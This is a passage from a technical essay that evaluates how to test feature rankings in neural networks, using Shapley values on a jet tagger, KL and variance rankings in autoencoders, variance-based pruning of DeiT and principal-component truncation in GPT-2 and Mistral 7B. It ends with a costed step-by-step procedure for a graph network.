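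The researchers trained a small tagger on four features of each jet, including its width and its number of particles. They then computed each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in the output when that feature is added to a set of known features, taken over every possible set of the other features. To evaluate a set, the standard method fills in the missing features with values from other jets, whether or not those values are consistent with the known ones.

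Narrow jets typically come from quarks, but the Shapley values indicated that a narrow width pushed the tagger toward "gluon". Vent and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between width and number of particles. The tagger had learned that a narrow jet with many particles is characteristic of gluons, and the Shapley method didn't account for how the two features occur together. When they replaced width with a ratio nearly independent of the number of particles, the new feature's scores were easy to interpret. In a larger set of correlated features, the apparent effect of a measure of how energy is spread between pairs of particles reversed, although the measure's physical meaning hadn't changed.

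How serious this is depends on whether the scores are meant to explain the tagger or the physics. If the tagger treats narrow jets with many particles as gluon-like, the negative scores may describe the tagger fairly well but the physics badly. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also notes that a high Shapley score for an input doesn't establish how information flows between a network's internal parts. Testing message components requires changing them directly.

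Correlated message components raise the same problem. If two components both carry the vertical force, replacing only one gives the node model a contradictory pair of values that never occurred in training. Replacing both with values from a single other particle keeps the pair consistent.

### One at a time or together

Removing components one at a time can overstate or understate their importance. In the table, f and h are independent quantities with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct prediction is f. Removing a component means setting it to 0, its mean.

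| Components | How the node model predicts f | Squared error without the first | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f and f | half of each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| f + 10h and h | the first minus 10 times the second | 101 | 100 | 1 |

With two copies, each component seems only a quarter as important as the quantity they carry. In the second row, each component seems about 100 times as important as it should, because removing one leaves the other's contribution of 10h uncancelled.

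Cumulative removal avoids some of these errors. A researcher can remove components from the bottom of the ranking upward, or start with all of them removed and restore them from the top. The second version directly tests whether the top few components are enough. However, each component's effect depends on which others are already present, so judging a ranking requires comparing it with a random order and the order from a competing rule.

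### Restoring components in KL order

Aka and colleagues used cumulative restoration to check KL ranking on an ordinary variational autoencoder, although their paper introduces Balanced Neural ODEs, which combine such an autoencoder with a learned equation for how a system changes over time. The autoencoder reconstructed five temperature curves of 337 time steps each from 512 latent features. The data came from 2,048 simulations of the thermal network described earlier, and β was 0.001.

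In one experiment, researchers ranked the latent features by average KL divergence and set them all to zero. They then restored the features one at a time from the top of the ranking, measuring the mean squared error each time.

| Hidden numbers restored | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| First 5 | 0.09 |
| All 512 | 0.04 |

The first five hidden numbers in the ranking account for 94% of the total improvement, and the gains shrank further down. Aka and colleagues take this as support for using average KL divergence to identify active hidden numbers. They chose their threshold of 0.1 nats after trying several values. Replacing a hidden number with 0 is reasonable because the KL penalty pushes the average of each one toward 0.

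The other 507 hidden numbers removed more than half of the remaining error, although the paper calls their contribution marginal. Many low scores can add up. If each of the 507 carried 0.01 nats, together they could carry about 5 nats, and none would come close to the threshold.

Aka and colleagues tested one system and restored its hidden numbers only in KL order, not by standard deviation or at random, so the result doesn't show that KL ranking is better than another rule. In a fully converged network, ranking by the standard deviation of the means gives the same order, so it would have passed the same test.

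### A score that combines KL and removal

Dong and Gao (2021), in *ELBD*, build removal into the ranking itself. A variational autoencoder trains to maximize the evidence lower bound, which rewards good reconstruction and subtracts the KL divergence. Their score, the evidence lower bound difference, measures how much the two parts of this objective change without a given latent feature:

score = absolute change in reconstruction loss when the feature becomes zero + the feature's average KL divergence.

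The algorithm takes the absolute change pixel by pixel, so an improvement in one part of an image can't cancel damage in another.

This score can't serve as an independent test of KL ranking, because the KL divergence is part of it. The idle offset described earlier would score 4.5 even if it had no effect on the decoder's output. Reporting the two parts separately would solve this, since the reconstruction part is an ordinary removal test that replaces the component's value with zero.

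Dong and Gao compared their score with nine other selection methods on seven image datasets. For each image, they redrew the selected features several times and averaged the decoder's outputs, which should help most when the selected features matter. On handwritten digits, this reduced a standard autoencoder's reconstruction error from 40.5 to 31.3 with their score, and to between 31.5 and 38.1 with the other methods. Their score's lead over the next-best method is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.45. None of the nine methods was a plain ranking by variance or by KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't help choose between those two.

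The score also takes more computation than either simple ranking. With 50 latent features and 10,000 images, it requires 500,000 runs of the decoder with one feature removed, although a smaller batch of images would work too.

### Variance-Based Pruning

The most detailed removal tests of variance ranking come from research on making networks smaller. In *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (ICCV 2025), Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache remove hidden neurons from image classifiers in three steps.

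1. Run images through the network and record the mean and variance of each hidden neuron's output.
2. Remove the neurons with the lowest variance, comparing neurons across all layers.
3. Multiply each removed neuron's mean by its outgoing weights, and add the result to the constants of the next layer.

The third step has the same effect as replacing each neuron with its average, but the smaller network no longer computes the neuron. Berisha and colleagues argue that variance is the optimal criterion because replacing a neuron with its mean causes an average squared error equal to the neuron's variance. This is true of the neuron's own output, but the error that reaches the next layer also depends on the outgoing weights, which the ranking leaves out.

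The table compares variance ranking with two other rules. Magnitude pruning removes the neurons with the smallest weights, and SNIP uses gradients to estimate which connections affect the loss. Each rule removed half of the hidden neurons from three sizes of the image classifier DeiT. The first number in each pair is the accuracy right after removal, and the second is the accuracy after ten more passes through the training data.

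| Model and original accuracy | Magnitude | SNIP | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 72.02% | 3.56%, then 68.49% | 24.89%, then 69.10% | 39.58%, then 70.61% |
| Small, 79.70% | 4.05%, then 76.55% | 52.39%, then 77.27% | 64.44%, then 78.62% |
| Base, 81.73% | 0.37%, then 78.88% | 53.24%, then 80.40% | 66.40%, then 80.99% |

(For the Tiny model, another table in the paper gives a final accuracy of 69.70% instead of 70.61%, which is still the highest of the three.)

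Variance ranking did best in every case, but the treatment of the means may explain much of its lead. When the researchers left out the third step for the Base model, which amounts to replacing the removed neurons with zero, accuracy right after removal fell from 66.40% to 26.04%. When they kept that step but didn't select neurons by variance, accuracy was 55.19%. Correcting for the means therefore made a larger difference than the ranking did. In their comparison, the researchers don't mention making this correction under the other two rules. If they didn't make it, SNIP's 53.24% should be compared with the 26.04% for variance ranking without the correction, which would put SNIP ahead.

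These experiments also show that retraining can hide a difference. Right after removal, replacing neurons with their averages gave an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than replacing them with zero. After ten more training passes, the gap was 0.37 points. The remaining weights had adjusted, so the final accuracy is weak evidence of what the original network used. The same applies to pruning during training, where the network retrains after every removal.

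For a graph network, a useful compromise is to freeze the edge model and retrain only the node model. This tests whether the selected components already contain enough information, because the frozen edge model can't move missing information into them.

Where in the network variance is measured also matters. When Berisha and colleagues ranked neurons by their variance before the activation function, accuracy right after removal was 0.43% instead of 66.40%. The activation function can shrink large variations among negative values to almost nothing, so they barely reach the next layer. This is another reason to rank the summed messages as well as the individual ones.

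### Keeping only the directions that vary most

Other removal tests rank principal components, rather than single neurons, by variance. Salfati kept only the leading components in the middle layers of GPT-2, an early language model with 768 hidden numbers per layer, without retraining it.

| Directions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
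| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Keeping enough directions to preserve 99.9% of the variance would still triple the perplexity. This is strong evidence against using a share of variance to choose the number of directions.

The result is weaker evidence against the variance order. Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity, the same product as in the removal formula for the average. But when Salfati added a little noise along each direction, all 768 had about the same average sensitivity. With equal sensitivity, importance and variance give the same order, so the top eight directions by variance would still be the best eight. More likely, the low-variance directions matter together, or the small-noise measurement doesn't predict the effect of a large removal.

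A comparison on Mistral 7B gives more direct evidence about the ranking order. Salfati found the 128 directions in a middle layer that best predict the last layer's output. They overlap by only 4% with the 128 directions that vary most, about as much as two random sets would in 4,096 dimensions. The predictive directions also gave a 23% higher R².

In the language-model experiment by Tan and colleagues, described earlier, nearly all the loss in quality came from keeping only 32 principal components of each layer's input and 8 of its output. Replacing one layer with formulas raised perplexity by 0.444.

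The formulas did somewhat better than compression alone, especially when the researchers replaced many layers, possibly because the search fitted the formulas to compressed inputs, while the original layers were never trained on them. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much information compression loses. Tan and colleagues also didn't try other sets of 32 directions, so we can't tell from this test whether they chose the wrong directions or too few.

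Variance ranking did much better on a jet tagger. Vent and colleagues took a graph network that summarizes each jet in 64 numbers and trained new classifiers on the leading principal components of those numbers. Their performance measure was the probability that a classifier gives a random quark jet a higher quark score than a random gluon jet. With three components, this probability was above 0.89, and with five it matched the full network's value of about 0.90.

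Retraining probably explains part of the contrast with GPT-2, because the new classifiers could adapt to the missing directions. The task is also much simpler, since a tagger has to produce only one number. When the researchers trained another network to compress the 64 numbers into one, it still reached 0.893. The result shows that a few high-variance directions contain enough information to classify jets, but not that the original classifier relied only on those directions.

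### A procedure and its cost

The steps below test a ranking on the four-particle spring network. The times assume that the node model has two hidden layers of 300 units, like the edge model, and that the computer performs 50 billion multiplications per second. One run of the node model on 1,000 snapshots, or 4,000 particles, then takes about 0.01 seconds.

1. **Record the sums.** Run the edge model on 1,000 snapshots that the network didn't train on, and save the 100 summed components for every particle. This takes about 0.03 seconds. For a force like 1/r², add a separate set of snapshots with close encounters.
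2. **Compute the rankings.** Use a different set of 1,000 snapshots, so that chance features of one sample don't affect both the ranking and the test. A network trained with the KL penalty allows both rankings, at a cost of another 0.03 seconds.
3. **Remove each component alone.** Replace its sum with the average over particles, then with the sum from a random other particle, and then with zero. These 300 runs take about 3 seconds. Record the change in the predictions as well as the rise in error, because a removal can change many predictions without making them worse on average. In a network with noisy messages, use the same noise before and after each removal. If only zero has a large effect, the component is probably an offset.
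4. **Restore the components in order.** Start with all 100 at their averages and restore them from the top of each ranking. Do the same for 20 random orders. Each order takes about 1 second. A good ranking should reduce the error much faster than the random orders do.
5. **Try every pair.** Keep two components at a time and fix the other 98 at their averages. There are 4,950 pairs, which take about 50 seconds. In three dimensions, the 161,700 groups of three would take just under half an hour. This shows how close the rule's choice comes to the best possible one. If even the best pair predicts badly, the network has spread the forces over more components, and no choice of two will be enough.
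6. **Retrain the node model.** Freeze the edge model and train a new node model on the rule's pair, then another on the best pair from step 5. Each should take at most about half an hour on a cloud GPU, like the shortened training runs described earlier. If the rule's pair does badly in step 5 but well after retraining, it contains the forces, but the original node model also depended on other components.
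7. **Repeat with other networks.** Train at least five networks from different random starts and run the whole test on each. With shortened runs, training the networks takes about 2.5 hours and step 6 adds up to 5 more. A rule that finds the best pair in one network may have been lucky, so compare how often each rule succeeds and how much error it adds when it fails.
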